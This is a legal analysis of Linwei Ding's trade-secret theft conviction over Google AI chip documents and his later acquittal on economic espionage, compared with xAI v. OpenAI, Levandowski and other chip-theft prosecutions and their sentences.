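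A recent civil ruling shows that strong evidence of theft does not remove the need to prove secrecy. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit described how people with thousands of Comet's confidential documents delivered complete designs for XP's new product lines in nine days. A jury had awarded Comet $40 million, but the trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove that the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. A divided appeals panel held that XP did not have to prove this and ordered a new trial, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. Criminal defendants never have to prove it either, because the burden of proof is on the government.

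### Value

The prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, Bloomberg Government reported. Google had spent more than 10 years and millions of dollars on that process. The defence replied that the value came from the billions Google had put into its infrastructure, and that a single document was like one piece of a complex puzzle.

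The defence's expert, Steve Novak, said it was "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate Google's system or parts of it, according to The Wire China. He may well have been right, but a document can be valuable without being a complete set of instructions. A competitor would pay for one that saved it from a single failed design, and trade-secret law counts potential value as well as actual value.

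Evidence from Ding's search for work and funding in China supported both sides. Before he uploaded anything, a recruiter passed on one company's worry that Google's systems were so self-contained that Google engineers might not adapt elsewhere. This fits the defence's argument, because know-how that works only inside Google has little value to other companies. But in April 2023, the investment firm Sinovation Ventures turned down a pitch from Ding and Yuan and said the implementation details needed more explanation. Prosecutors told the jury that when investors asked for technical detail, Ding uploaded more documents.

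Prosecutors could also point to Ding's sales pitch for his start-up, Zhisuan. A document he sent to colleagues there said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Founders often exaggerate to colleagues and investors, so this is weak evidence of what any particular file was worth. Ding also claimed to be one of fewer than 10 people in the world who could build such a platform, but that claim was about his own ability, which he was free to sell.

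### Reasonable protection

To show that Google had protected its secrets, the U.S. Department of Justice described guards, cameras at most building entrances, floors that only some badges gave access to, and a rule that employees must escort their guests. Google authenticated every device before letting it join the company network. Employees signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and keep no copies after leaving. They had security training when they joined and periodically afterwards.

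Ding's lawyers attacked the handling of the documents. Some had no confidentiality notice, while an image of a cartoon was labelled confidential. Bloomberg Government reported that his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Labels applied this inconsistently give an employee little help in identifying trade secrets.

The best defence argument on this point was that more than 160,000 people had access to many of the documents. Many of them must have had no connection to AI chips, which is hard to reconcile with the indictment's claim that access was restricted.

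Still, a company can share information with 160,000 people and keep it from competitors, provided that everyone who knows it has agreed to keep it confidential. Ding seems to have understood this. He told the FBI that he took "confidential" to mean confidential from competitors, The Wire China reported, though the jury never heard the interview. Wide access also has a business purpose, since an engineer fixing a fault in a data centre may need documents from several teams, but it makes theft easier.

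xAI claims to have had tighter controls. According to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, the company said that it gave only a small group of engineers and executives access to the code for its Grok models, limited transfers out of its systems and monitored unusual downloads. It also made departing employees certify that they had returned or deleted everything confidential. Li, the engineer it accuses of uploading its source code, allegedly signed such a certificate and broke it almost immediately. If the allegations are true, reasonable protection failed, which does not stop it from having been reasonable.

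### The personal-notes defence

Ding did keep personal notes in his Notes app. He had summarised a self-help book and, in a note called "Soft skills", reminded himself to communicate instead of criticising. His lawyers said he kept the work notes there for a similar reason.

A trade secret in a private notebook is still a trade secret. Ding also did much more than summarise, pasting text and thousands of screenshots from Google's internal site into his notes. If he had written what he learned in his own words, prosecutors would have found it much harder to separate Google's information from his own understanding.

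The jury also saw the message in which Ding told Yuan that the rules covered documents but not knowledge. He was only partly right, because the law can protect a memorised secret but not an engineer's general skill. The message was also awkward for the defence because it showed Ding knew the documents were restricted.

Defendants can also appeal over the issue of what they knew. Xiaorong You, a chemical engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets from former employers, argued that the trial judge had misstated what the government had to prove about her knowledge of the secrets. In *United States v. You*, the Sixth Circuit upheld her conviction but threw out her sentence.

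Fondo told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the alleged secrets. For a theft charge, this matters only as evidence of intent.

Ding's lawyers also suggested that Google and the government had worked together to target him, which nearly backfired. Judge Chhabria warned them that the suggestion created a "grave danger" that he would let prosecutors use the FBI interview he had excluded, according to Law360.

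### The verdict and the June 2026 order

The jury found Ding guilty on all seven theft counts and had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets he had stolen. The defence said the jury accepted 15, which would be about two per category. One secret in each category was presumably enough to convict him on the corresponding count.

It is unclear whether the jurors rejected the other 97 or just stopped once they had found enough. They deliberated for three hours, less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents, so they can hardly have debated every one. In their request for an acquittal or a new trial, Ding's lawyers blamed the prosecution's "overambitious scope" for gaps in its evidence, MLex reported.

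Chhabria refused that request on 29 June 2026. The reasoning MLex quotes concerns Ding's intent to benefit himself and Zhisuan, which was sufficient for theft. Ding made the first uploads well before he and Yuan had a plan for Zhisuan, but this did not matter because the intended beneficiary only had to be someone other than Google, and that could be Ding himself.

In the same passage the judge called the files "Google's trade secrets", so he evidently accepted that the jury could find they were trade secrets. He could refuse an acquittal without agreeing with the jury about every document. A judge has more freedom to weigh the evidence when deciding whether to order a new trial, but Chhabria refused that too.

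Two weeks earlier, Chhabria had rejected a separate request for a new trial, in which Ding claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360. The June order did not decide whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria ruled in Ding's favour on that question in August.

### One good document or a hundred

Levandowski and Zhang each pleaded guilty to one count about one document, so their prosecutions avoided most of these arguments. Levandowski's document was a tracking sheet of weekly updates on Google's self-driving project. It was not general engineering skill, and no outsider could have worked out its contents by examining a car. It presumably recorded what was going badly as well as what was going well, and so included some negative results.

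Zhang's document, the 25-page schematic of a circuit board, was equally specific. A jury could have recognized it as Apple's drawing of its own board without understanding self-driving cars.

The prosecutors in Ding's case based their charges on far more documents. This showed the scale of the copying and gave jurors several chances to find a secret in each category, but it also gave the defence many weak examples to challenge. The jury convicted Ding on every count, though a smaller selection might have worked as well and left less to argue about afterwards.

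When the jury in a trade-secret case uses a general verdict form, it can be impossible to tell which of the claimed secrets the jurors accepted. That becomes a problem if an appeals court later decides that one of them was not secret. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) covers a civil case in which a company called Crabar claimed six secrets, including spreadsheets and template files. The jury used a general form and found every defendant liable on every count.

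In Waymo's suit against Uber, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's proposed *Special Verdict Form* (2018) would have had jurors decide on each alleged trade secret separately, but the companies settled before the jury could use it.

### Talking about old work in a job interview

The most useful recent ruling on what engineers may say about how things worked at a former employer came in xAI's failed suit against OpenAI, although Judge Lin did not decide whether any of xAI's information was a trade secret.

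xAI alleged that Li had revealed its secrets in a presentation to OpenAI during his job interviews. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, Lin went through what xAI said was in his slides. They allegedly covered training recipes, the sources of problems in post-training (the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour), the methods that had given the best results, and faults found in xAI's own training. This is almost a catalogue of machine-learning know-how, including the negative results.

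Lin held that asking candidates about their previous work is routine in hiring, and that even asking about the "technical aspects" of a project is not a request for secrets. xAI also had not shown how much detail Li gave, so Lin could not infer that OpenAI's engineers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing a trade secret. The level of detail matters because an engineer can describe reinforcement learning, a method of training a model by rewarding good results, in general terms familiar to any specialist or in enough detail to reveal months of work.

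The first slide was marked "confidential", but Lin thought this proved little. Li might not have shown it or read it aloud. The interviewers could have thought the word referred to his promise to keep the recruitment process private. Even if they took it to mean xAI's confidential information, much of what companies keep confidential is not a trade secret. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which the label named the document's owner and the recipient was told not to show the document to others. Companies could easily put their names on their slides too.

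Lin also held that a company does not "acquire" a secret under the civil statute by passively receiving it. She had applied similar reasoning to another engineer, Fraiture, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), written before the first dismissal. Fraiture allegedly sent xAI's source code to a personal device by AirDrop the day after accepting OpenAI's offer. Lin tentatively thought this did not make OpenAI liable without some sign that he used the code there, because otherwise any employer could be liable for what a new recruit had secretly taken.

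This reasoning protects the new employer far more than the engineer. An engineer who copies a secret can be guilty of a crime before starting the new job, and knowingly possessing a stolen secret is also a crime if the other elements of the offense are present. Ding's conviction and xAI's defeat are consistent because prosecutors had to prove what Ding did and intended, while xAI had to connect OpenAI to what OpenAI's recruits had allegedly done.

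California law also limits what an employer can do about what an engineer remembers. Courts in some states accept the theory of inevitable disclosure, under which a former employee in a similar job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California courts reject it, as Beck Reed Riden explains, because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor. A company there needs evidence that someone acquired, disclosed or used a secret.

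Apple fared better than xAI when it claimed that an engineer had taken Apple Watch secrets to the Chinese phone maker Oppo. A judge refused to dismiss the claims, even though Oppo had made arguments similar to OpenAI's, according to AppleInsider's *Oppo can't get accusations of Apple Watch trade secret theft dismissed* (2026).

### Proving use, and secrets that age

A company suing a competitor often has to prove that the competitor used its secret, which is particularly difficult with AI. When someone steals a customer list, the customers start getting calls, but the only visible result of a stolen training recipe may be a better model, and every AI company keeps releasing better models. Beck Reed Riden points out that even the developers cannot fully explain how a model's abilities arose.

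Courts have accepted indirect evidence in similar cases. In 2019 the self-driving company WeRide won an early court order against a start-up founded by its former chief executive and former head of hardware technology. The start-up demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after one of them left, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The start-up also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide did. Arguing from speed was easier in 2019, before AI tools could write much of the code.

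Prosecutors have a considerable advantage because they do not have to prove that the secrets were used. They also have less reason to worry about secrets going out of date. Three and a half years passed between Ding's first uploads and his trial, long enough for a chip design to lose much of its value. But the jury had to decide whether the files were valuable secrets when he took them, and Chhabria regarded the theft as complete by April 2023.

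A secret's age matters more in a civil suit, because a court order protecting the secret is useful only while the secret has value. xAI's claims concerned the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model. By the time Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026, competitors could have independently worked out or published some of the same methods.

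## Proving an intent to benefit a foreign government

On 20 August 2026, nearly seven months after the jury convicted Ding on every count, Judge Chhabria acquitted him of all seven counts of economic espionage and left the seven theft convictions in place. The judge called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element, Ding's intent or knowledge that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

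An intent to benefit a foreign government is harder to prove than theft because the employer's logs contain little evidence of it. Evidence that an engineer hoped to help a ministry in Beijing, for example, tends to be in messages, contracts and conversations with people abroad, whom American investigators cannot easily question. Prosecutors must also show that the engineer had this intent when taking the secret. Timing is rarely a problem in a theft case, because nearly everyone who takes files means to benefit somebody, even if only themselves.

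### Benefit, instrumentality and agent

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that he could not have committed espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria rejected this argument on 11 June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution* (2025). He wrote that the word "espionage" in the statute's title did not change the text, which does not require any government involvement.

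The lawyers also argued that an espionage charge required Ding to have disclosed the secrets, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. Chhabria disagreed, because it is enough to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. He read "benefit" broadly, partly because of the law's legislative history and partly because Congress had specified an economic benefit for theft but not for espionage.

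But Chhabria distinguished between the Chinese government and China as a country. Prosecutors had argued that Ding knew about China's AI policies and wanted to help the country meet its goals. Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state rather than take an opportunity it offered. A founder whose start-up makes the Chinese economy more productive is not a spy just because the government may well be pleased.

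The statute's broad definition of a foreign instrumentality can cover a university as well as a company. In the prosecution of Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company accused of obtaining DuPont's process for making a white pigment, the Ninth Circuit contrasted this definition with the one in the law on sovereign immunity. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) explains that courts have read the immunity law to require direct majority ownership by the state. A company can therefore count as a foreign instrumentality in an espionage case without qualifying for sovereign immunity.

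A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. This term has mattered less in the chip cases, where prosecutors have mostly relied on an intent to benefit universities and state-owned companies.

### The dates in Ding's case

The uploads came first, and nearly all the evidence about the Chinese state came months later.

| Date | Event | Evidence of a link to the Chinese state |
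|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding makes the first uploads | None direct |
| 1 June 2022 to 17 April 2023 | Period covered by all seven espionage counts | None direct |
| 2 May 2023 | Uploads to the first account end | None direct |
| September–October 2023 | Ding makes plans involving state-linked bodies | Yes |
| 17 November 2023 | Ding circulates slides to colleagues at his start-up, Zhisuan | They cite national AI policies |
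| December 2023 | Ding prepares an application to a Shanghai talent programme | The government sponsors such programmes |
| 14 December 2023 | Zhisuan memo on future customers | It includes government agencies and universities |
| Second half of December 2023 | Ding downloads the secrets to his own laptop | Same period as the application and memo |

In three paragraphs of the superseding indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice set out its evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, which consisted of the slides, the talent application and the memo. The earliest of these dates from exactly seven months after the last day charged. The espionage counts have almost the same dates as the theft counts. Those dates suited the theft charges because Ding took the files then.

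Prosecutors had somewhat more evidence of Ding's intent at the trial. In his talent program application, he wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing infrastructure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*, the evidence also showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping one or both develop an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom machine-learning chips.

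Chhabria had already relied on a company memo about seeking business from public universities and city governments, apparently the one from 14 December 2023, when he refused to dismiss the espionage counts in 2025. He only had to decide then whether the allegations, if true, could amount to the crime. The eight-month gap between the memo and the last charged upload became a problem once prosecutors had to prove what Ding was thinking when he made the uploads.

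### Why the later evidence did not reach back

Jurors can use a person's later actions as evidence of earlier intent, and they often have little other evidence of it. At a hearing in May 2026, prosecutor Casey Boome argued that it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could do so in this case. Chhabria replied that it was "too great a leap" from Ding's dealings in November to his intentions the previous spring, Courthouse News reported.

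The judge had good reason to be doubtful, because Ding's situation had changed. When he made the first uploads in 2022, he was discussing a salaried job at Rongshu, an early-stage company run by somebody else. By the autumn of 2023, he was running Zhisuan and looking for money and customers. A Chinese start-up that wanted to sell computing infrastructure would eventually have considered universities and city governments. Ding's plans that autumn are therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not he intended to benefit the Chinese government in 2022.

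Boome also told the court that a jury could find Ding came up with the plan to partner with state bodies as early as May 2022, according to Courthouse News. That inference seems strained, since the plan concerned the success of a company he had not yet founded.

The evidence that secured the theft convictions made this inference even weaker. Chhabria had already accepted in June that Ding made the uploads to benefit himself and Zhisuan, MLex reported. A wish to get rich explains the uploads even if Ding had no wish to help the state. He could have had both motives, but prosecutors needed evidence from before the end of April 2023 that he wanted to help the state.

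### The December download

The timing of the December 2023 download was much better for the prosecution. Ding moved the stolen files to his own laptop less than two weeks before he resigned, in the same month as the talent application and the memo. If the download was itself a theft, he committed it when he allegedly intended to benefit a foreign government.

Chhabria doubted that anyone could steal the same information twice. He also told prosecutors that they had never argued to the jury that Ding committed theft in December, and that economic espionage requires a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the prosecutors could have fixed this with "a few sentences" at trial.

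The indictment did not help the prosecutors either. It describes Ding's upload of other files to a second account on 2 December but does not mention the download to his laptop, and the conduct charged in every count ends in April. The jurors convicted Ding of what prosecutors had charged and argued, so the judge could hardly uphold the verdict on a theory the jurors had not been asked to consider.

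### The case for one continuing crime

Molly Priedeman, one of the trial prosecutors, replied that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets, scheme and goal. In the prosecution's view, April 2023 was an artificial cutoff because Ding still had the files then and was still working towards the business he had taken them for.

The text of the law supports this argument. It lists copying, uploading, downloading and possessing a secret as ways to commit economic espionage, and the indictment charged Ding with all four. Nothing in that list obviously exempts a second copy. The download also did more than move files from one medium to another, as Chhabria put it. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and he could have carried the laptop onto the plane.

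There is also a policy argument against counting only the first taking. An engineer who steals secrets for personal gain and later decides to use them for a foreign government may escape the espionage charge, and Congress is unlikely to have wanted the order of events to matter so much. But sending the secrets to the government would be a new act that prosecutors could charge, which narrows the gap.

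The argument is probably strongest for possession. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld the espionage convictions of Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer who had kept company documents at home. Chung's dealings with Chinese officials went back decades, so the court could infer that he still intended to benefit China when agents found the papers. Ding had no such history in 2022, but he possessed Google's files throughout the autumn of 2023, when he was making plans with state bodies. A count for possessing stolen secrets in that period would have avoided the question of whether the download was a new theft.

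This would be a good argument if the indictment had covered later dates, but it gives much less support to the verdict Chhabria had to review. Even a continuing crime requires intent to benefit a foreign government at some point within the dates charged, and prosecutors chose dates that ended before their evidence of that intent began.

### Making money from the state

In his August ruling, Chhabria went further than the hearings had suggested. He thought the evidence from the later months was weak, even if the jury could have considered it. He wrote, in a passage quoted by MLex, that by the last four months of 2023 Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have a government affiliation.

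This is harder to reconcile with the 2025 ruling, in which Chhabria accepted that a plan to provide services directly to government bodies could satisfy the statute. A customer normally benefits from what it buys, so a plan to profit from selling the government a supercomputer sounds like a plan to benefit the government. He also noted that Ding had not intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government, although he had ruled in 2025 that disclosure was unnecessary.

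The two rulings are probably compatible, because in 2025 the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, while in 2026 he was judging what prosecutors had proved. The lack of any plan to hand over secrets can also be evidence about intent, even if the crime doesn't require such a plan. Still, an appeals court might reasonably ask how a seller can plan to profit from a buyer without expecting the buyer to get something in return.

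Ding's incompetence may also have helped him. Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, say that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of a foreign benefit. In his closing argument, Fondo told the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", Bloomberg Government reported. Vague and changing plans make it harder to tell what a defendant intended at any given moment.

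Prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) correctly reported. They did not have to prove that he worked for or colluded with that government, though some press accounts made that sound like the missing element. The Next Web wrote that prosecutors had never proved Ding was working for China, and Law360 referred to colluding with the Chinese government.

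### Hao Zhang, Fujian Jinhua and Pangang

The evidence of a foreign benefit was much stronger in the case of Hao Zhang, which is unrelated to the Apple case against Xiaolang Zhang. Hao Zhang worked at Skyworks, an American chip company, and his co-conspirator Wei Pang worked at Avago, another chip company. They stole designs for the filters that phones use to separate radio signals. In 2020, after a four-day trial without a jury, Judge Edward Davila found Zhang guilty of economic espionage, theft and conspiracy.

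By October 2006, Zhang and the others were planning a business in China to compete with the two companies. In 2009 Zhang and Pang became professors at Tianjin University, partly because they had committed to starting a laboratory there. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*, the university knew about the trade secrets they brought and guided them as they applied for Chinese patents and set up a shell company in the Cayman Islands. That company and a subsidiary of the university then formed a joint venture to manufacture the products.

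Davila found that Zhang intended to start the business with stolen information and *knew* that it would benefit instrumentalities of the Chinese government, including the university. Zhang, who received 18 months in prison, may have cared mainly about his own success, as Ding did, but he almost certainly knew that the state university would benefit, because it employed him and its subsidiary was a partner in the business. The dates also support the finding, since the conspiracy and thefts described in the announcement ran from 2010 to 2015, after he had become a professor.

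Prosecutors had nearly the opposite problem with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker. Jinhua was state-owned, so a benefit to it was a benefit to a foreign instrumentality. Prosecutors charged it in 2018 along with UMC, the Taiwanese company that Ho had joined after allegedly taking files from Micron. UMC, which was developing memory technology for Jinhua, pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. But evidence that UMC's engineers stole secrets did not show that Jinhua took part or knew. Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it in February 2024, finding that the government had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's secrets.

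The Justice Department alleged that Pangang companies had signed contracts worth about $28 million with Walter Liew, a California engineer who supplied them with DuPont's technology. A jury convicted Liew in 2014. The companies did not go to trial until 7 July 2026, and six days later the government permanently dropped its case against them without giving a reason.

| Defendant | Link to the Chinese state | When the link arose | Outcome |
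|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Zhang | Job at a state university, whose subsidiary joined the business | Before the period of the convictions | Convicted by a judge |
| Fujian Jinhua | Was itself state-owned | Before the alleged theft | Acquitted by a judge, who found no proof that it misappropriated secrets |
| Pangang companies | Were themselves state-owned | Before the alleged theft | Government dropped the case during the trial |
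| Linwei Ding | Hoped-for customers and a talent programme | After the charged uploads | Convicted by a jury, then acquitted by the judge |

These cases suggest that prosecutors win convictions most easily against individuals who already have a state employer, partner or buyer at the time of the theft. When the defendant is a state-owned company, the foreign benefit is obvious, but prosecutors have to connect the company to a theft that someone else usually carried out.

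### What prosecutors could do differently

Prosecutors can guard against failing to prove this intent by charging theft alongside espionage, as they did in Ding's case. The theft counts survived and led to a prison term of one year less a day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). If prosecutors had charged only espionage, Ding would not have been convicted.

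Prosecutors should also choose the dates of an espionage count to match their evidence of intent, instead of copying them from the theft count. If the link to a foreign state appears late, they can charge possession or later copying separately and tell the jury plainly that this is a crime in itself. Having jurors state on the verdict form which act they relied on would help if a judge later rejects one of the theories.

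The espionage counts against Ding might have failed even with better drafting, given Chhabria's view of the evidence from late 2023. When the only sign of a foreign benefit is a sales plan or a patriotic line in a funding application, prosecutors may be wiser to charge theft alone, as they did in Ding's first indictment. Adding the espionage counts raised the maximum sentence but also led to months of argument and a public defeat.

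### Whether the government has appealed

No government appeal appears to have been reported, though prosecutors could have filed a notice that the press missed. Ding was appealing by 19 October 2026, according to MLex. The government normally has 30 days to appeal from the ruling or the defendant's notice of appeal, whichever is later. If Ding had filed his notice by the date of that report, the government's deadline passed by 18 November at the latest, unless the court extended it.

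Prosecutors could appeal Ding's acquittal because the jury had already convicted him, so an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. They could not appeal Jinhua's acquittal because the judge's decision was itself the verdict. In Ding's case, an appeals court would examine the evidence afresh and in the light most favourable to the prosecution. The Next Web described the standard for such an appeal as demanding, but that description fits the test for overturning a jury's verdict. The government would have had a fair chance on the meaning of "benefit", but it would still have needed evidence from before May 2023 that Ding had the Chinese state in mind.

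## Pleas, convictions and sentences in the United States

On 1 September 2026, twelve days after acquitting Ding of espionage, Judge Chhabria sentenced him on the seven theft counts. Ding received one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release under a probation officer. The jury had convicted him in January on fourteen counts with maximum terms totaling 175 years, which the acquittal reduced to 70.

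### Eight sentences compared

The table adds three engineers to the cases already described. Peter Kisang Kim designed chips at Broadcom for more than 20 years and took files about its network-switch chips to a Chinese start-up. Haoyang Yu designed chips at Analog Devices in Massachusetts and ran a business on the side. The third engineer lived in Arizona.

| Defendant | Convicted of | Plea or trial | Arrest or charge to sentence | Maximum per count | Prison term | Restitution |
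|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Theft, seven counts | Jury trial | 2 years 6 months | 10 years | 12 months less a day (on appeal) | About $190,000 |
| Anthony Levandowski | Theft, one count | Plea | 11 months | 10 years | 18 months, then pardoned | $756,499 |
| Xiaolang Zhang | Theft, one count | Plea | 5 years 7 months | 10 years | 120 days | $146,984 |
| Hao Zhang | Economic espionage, theft and conspiracy | Trial by judge | 5 years 3 months | 15 years for espionage | 18 months | $476,835 |
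| Peter Kisang Kim | Theft, three counts | Plea | Under 1 year | 10 years | 8 months | Unclear |
| Haoyang Yu | Possessing a stolen trade secret, one count | Jury trial | 4 years | 10 years | 6 months | Unclear |
| Chenguang Gong | Theft, one count | Plea | Under 2 years | 10 years | 46 months | $77,408 |
| Arizona chip-design defendant | Conspiracy | Plea | Unclear | Unclear | Time served | Unclear |

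Ding's term is the middle one of the seven whose length is known, and Gong received by far the longest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Gong's files covered technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, tracking hypersonic missiles and helping American fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong also paid a $100,000 fine.

The Arizona defendant, an Israeli citizen living in Scottsdale, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. A sentence of time served covers only the days a defendant has already spent in custody.

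The defendants in this group who pleaded guilty did not clearly receive shorter sentences than those who went to trial. Ding, Hao Zhang and Yu went to trial and received between 6 and 18 months, while the four who pleaded guilty and whose terms are known received between 4 and 46 months. These cases are far too few and too varied to show that a plea makes no difference. Yu, for example, was sentenced for much less than prosecutors had accused him of, because the jury acquitted him of most charges.

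Judge Davila sentenced both Zhangs. Hao Zhang, the only one of the eight with a surviving espionage conviction, received a term more than four times as long as Xiaolang Zhang's. After Hao Zhang's conviction, John Demers, then head of the National Security Division, called the prosecutions a "cautionary tale", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Two months later, Hao Zhang received a tenth of the maximum sentence for a single espionage count.

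Three defendants in the main group, the Ghandali sisters and Khosravi, are awaiting trial. They are charged with obstruction as well as theft, and the obstruction charges carry a maximum of 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for theft. No outcome appears to have been reported for a fourth, Jizhong Chen, nearly eight years after his arrest.

### What each side asked for

Prosecutors and defense lawyers can disagree widely about the sentence even after a plea deal, as they did in Levandowski's case. Prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison, while his lawyers asked for a year of home confinement and 200 hours of community service, partly because COVID-19 was then spreading in prisons.

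Prosecutors called Levandowski's overall conduct "brazen and shocking", according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and argued that taking a secret on his way out was exactly what Congress meant to criminalise. Judge Alsup said "this is the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and refused home confinement because it would encourage other brilliant engineers to steal. But he set the sentence at 18 months, as Fortune (2020) reported, and let Levandowski delay going to prison until the pandemic eased.

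Alsup had also presided over Waymo's suit against Uber, so he knew far more about the downloads than a judge normally learns from a plea to one count. That may be why he described a massive crime even though the conviction concerned a single tracking sheet.

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They argued that Google had lost nothing and that prosecutors could not show that Ding meant to harm the company financially. They also cited Judge Chhabria's findings that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground, which they said undermined the government's theory of intended loss.

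This was a clever use of an unflattering ruling, but a limited one, because a thief can intend a large loss and be too disorganised to cause it. The better argument is that Ding's poor prospects made any estimate of the harm speculative.

### Levandowski's guideline range

The US Sentencing Guidelines assign a crime a number, called the offence level. A table then converts that number and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months in prison. Levandowski admitted in his plea agreement that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. The calculation below is for someone without a criminal record and uses the November 2018 manual, which was in force when Alsup sentenced him.

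| Step | Levels | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base level for theft of trade secrets | 6 | 6 |
| Loss above $550,000 but not above $1.5 million | +14 | 20 |
| Accepting responsibility and pleading guilty early | −3 | 17 |

Level 17 gives a guideline range of 24 to 30 months. Prosecutors asked for 27 months, the middle of that range, and Alsup imposed 18, six months below the bottom. The $95,000 fine is also consistent with level 17, since it was the top of the guideline fine range for that level.

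The loss accounts for 14 of Levandowski's 20 offense levels before the credit for pleading guilty. Without it, he would have had the lowest range in the sentencing table, zero to six months. A loss one dollar above $1.5 million would have added two more levels and raised the range to 30 to 37 months. The $1.5 million in the plea agreement is exactly the top of a band in the loss table, so the two sides probably agreed on a band instead of trying to work out what the tracking sheet was worth.

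A much higher loss figure was at least arguable. If a judge had used the $245 million of Uber shares that Waymo received in the settlement, the sentencing range would have been 87 to 108 months, even with credit for the plea. The settlement covered more than one document, and a settlement does not measure loss, but the comparison shows how much a defendant can gain by negotiating the loss figure.

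Levandowski's credit for pleading guilty had a smaller effect. It took about 10 months off his sentencing range, which would otherwise have been 33 to 41 months, at level 20. The dismissal of the other 32 counts mattered mainly because it limited the loss that prosecutors would attribute to him.

### Changes to the guidelines since 2020

In November 2023, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, introduced a two-level reduction for most non-violent offenders with no criminal record. If Levandowski had been sentenced in 2024 and qualified for the reduction, his range would have been 18 to 24 months. His actual sentence of 18 months would have been at the bottom of that range, whereas it was below the range that applied to him.

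In one of two changes in November 2024, the Commission moved the definition of loss from the commentary into the guideline itself, as the greater of actual and intended loss. A federal appeals court had refused to follow the commentary on intended loss. Including intended loss matters greatly in trade secret cases because a company still has its files after an engineer copies them. If only actual loss counted, many of these defendants would have a sentencing range close to zero.

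The other change stopped judges from counting most conduct of which the defendant had been acquitted in federal court. Until then, a judge could in principle have counted Ding's alleged plan to help the Chinese government when calculating his sentencing range, even after the acquittal. An intent to benefit a foreign government adds four levels to the offense level, and the judge must raise any result below 14 to 14.

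The ranges below illustrate how much these disputes could affect Ding's sentence. They assume he qualified for the two-level reduction and no other adjustment applied. The $1.5 million figure comes from Levandowski's case and is included for comparison, not as an estimate of Google's loss.

| Assumption | Final level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Theft only, no loss | 4 | 0–6 months |
| Espionage conviction stands, no loss | 12 | 10–16 months |
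| Theft only, loss of up to $1.5 million | 18 | 27–33 months |
| Espionage conviction stands, loss of up to $1.5 million | 22 | 41–51 months |

The top row is the range Ding's lawyers argued for. Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year, almost twice the maximum of that range, so the judge either found some loss, applied another increase or decided that the range was too low. But a loss in the millions would have suggested a far longer sentence.

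### Why actual terms are so far below the maximum

Congress sets the maximum sentence for a crime to fit the worst case it can imagine. For theft of trade secrets, that might be a repeat offender who ruins a company by selling its most valuable design. None of the eight defendants did anything like that.

The totals in news reports are also misleading because they add up the maximums on every count, which assumes that the judge will make the terms run one after another. In federal cases, the terms usually run at the same time, unless that would make the total shorter than the judge thinks the whole crime deserves. Ding's seven theft counts described one course of copying, so a 70-year sentence was unrealistic.

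Judges have also been much freer to sentence below the guideline range since 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. In deciding whether to grant such a sentence, called a variance, they consider the defendant's history and the nature of the crime. Engineers tend to do well on these factors because they usually have a family, a long career and no criminal record or history of violence.

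Prison terms can be much longer when a judge accepts a large loss figure. A judge sentenced the chemical engineer Xiaorong You to 14 years for economic espionage and theft after putting the intended loss at about $122 million. The Sixth Circuit threw out that sentence because of how the judge had calculated the figure.

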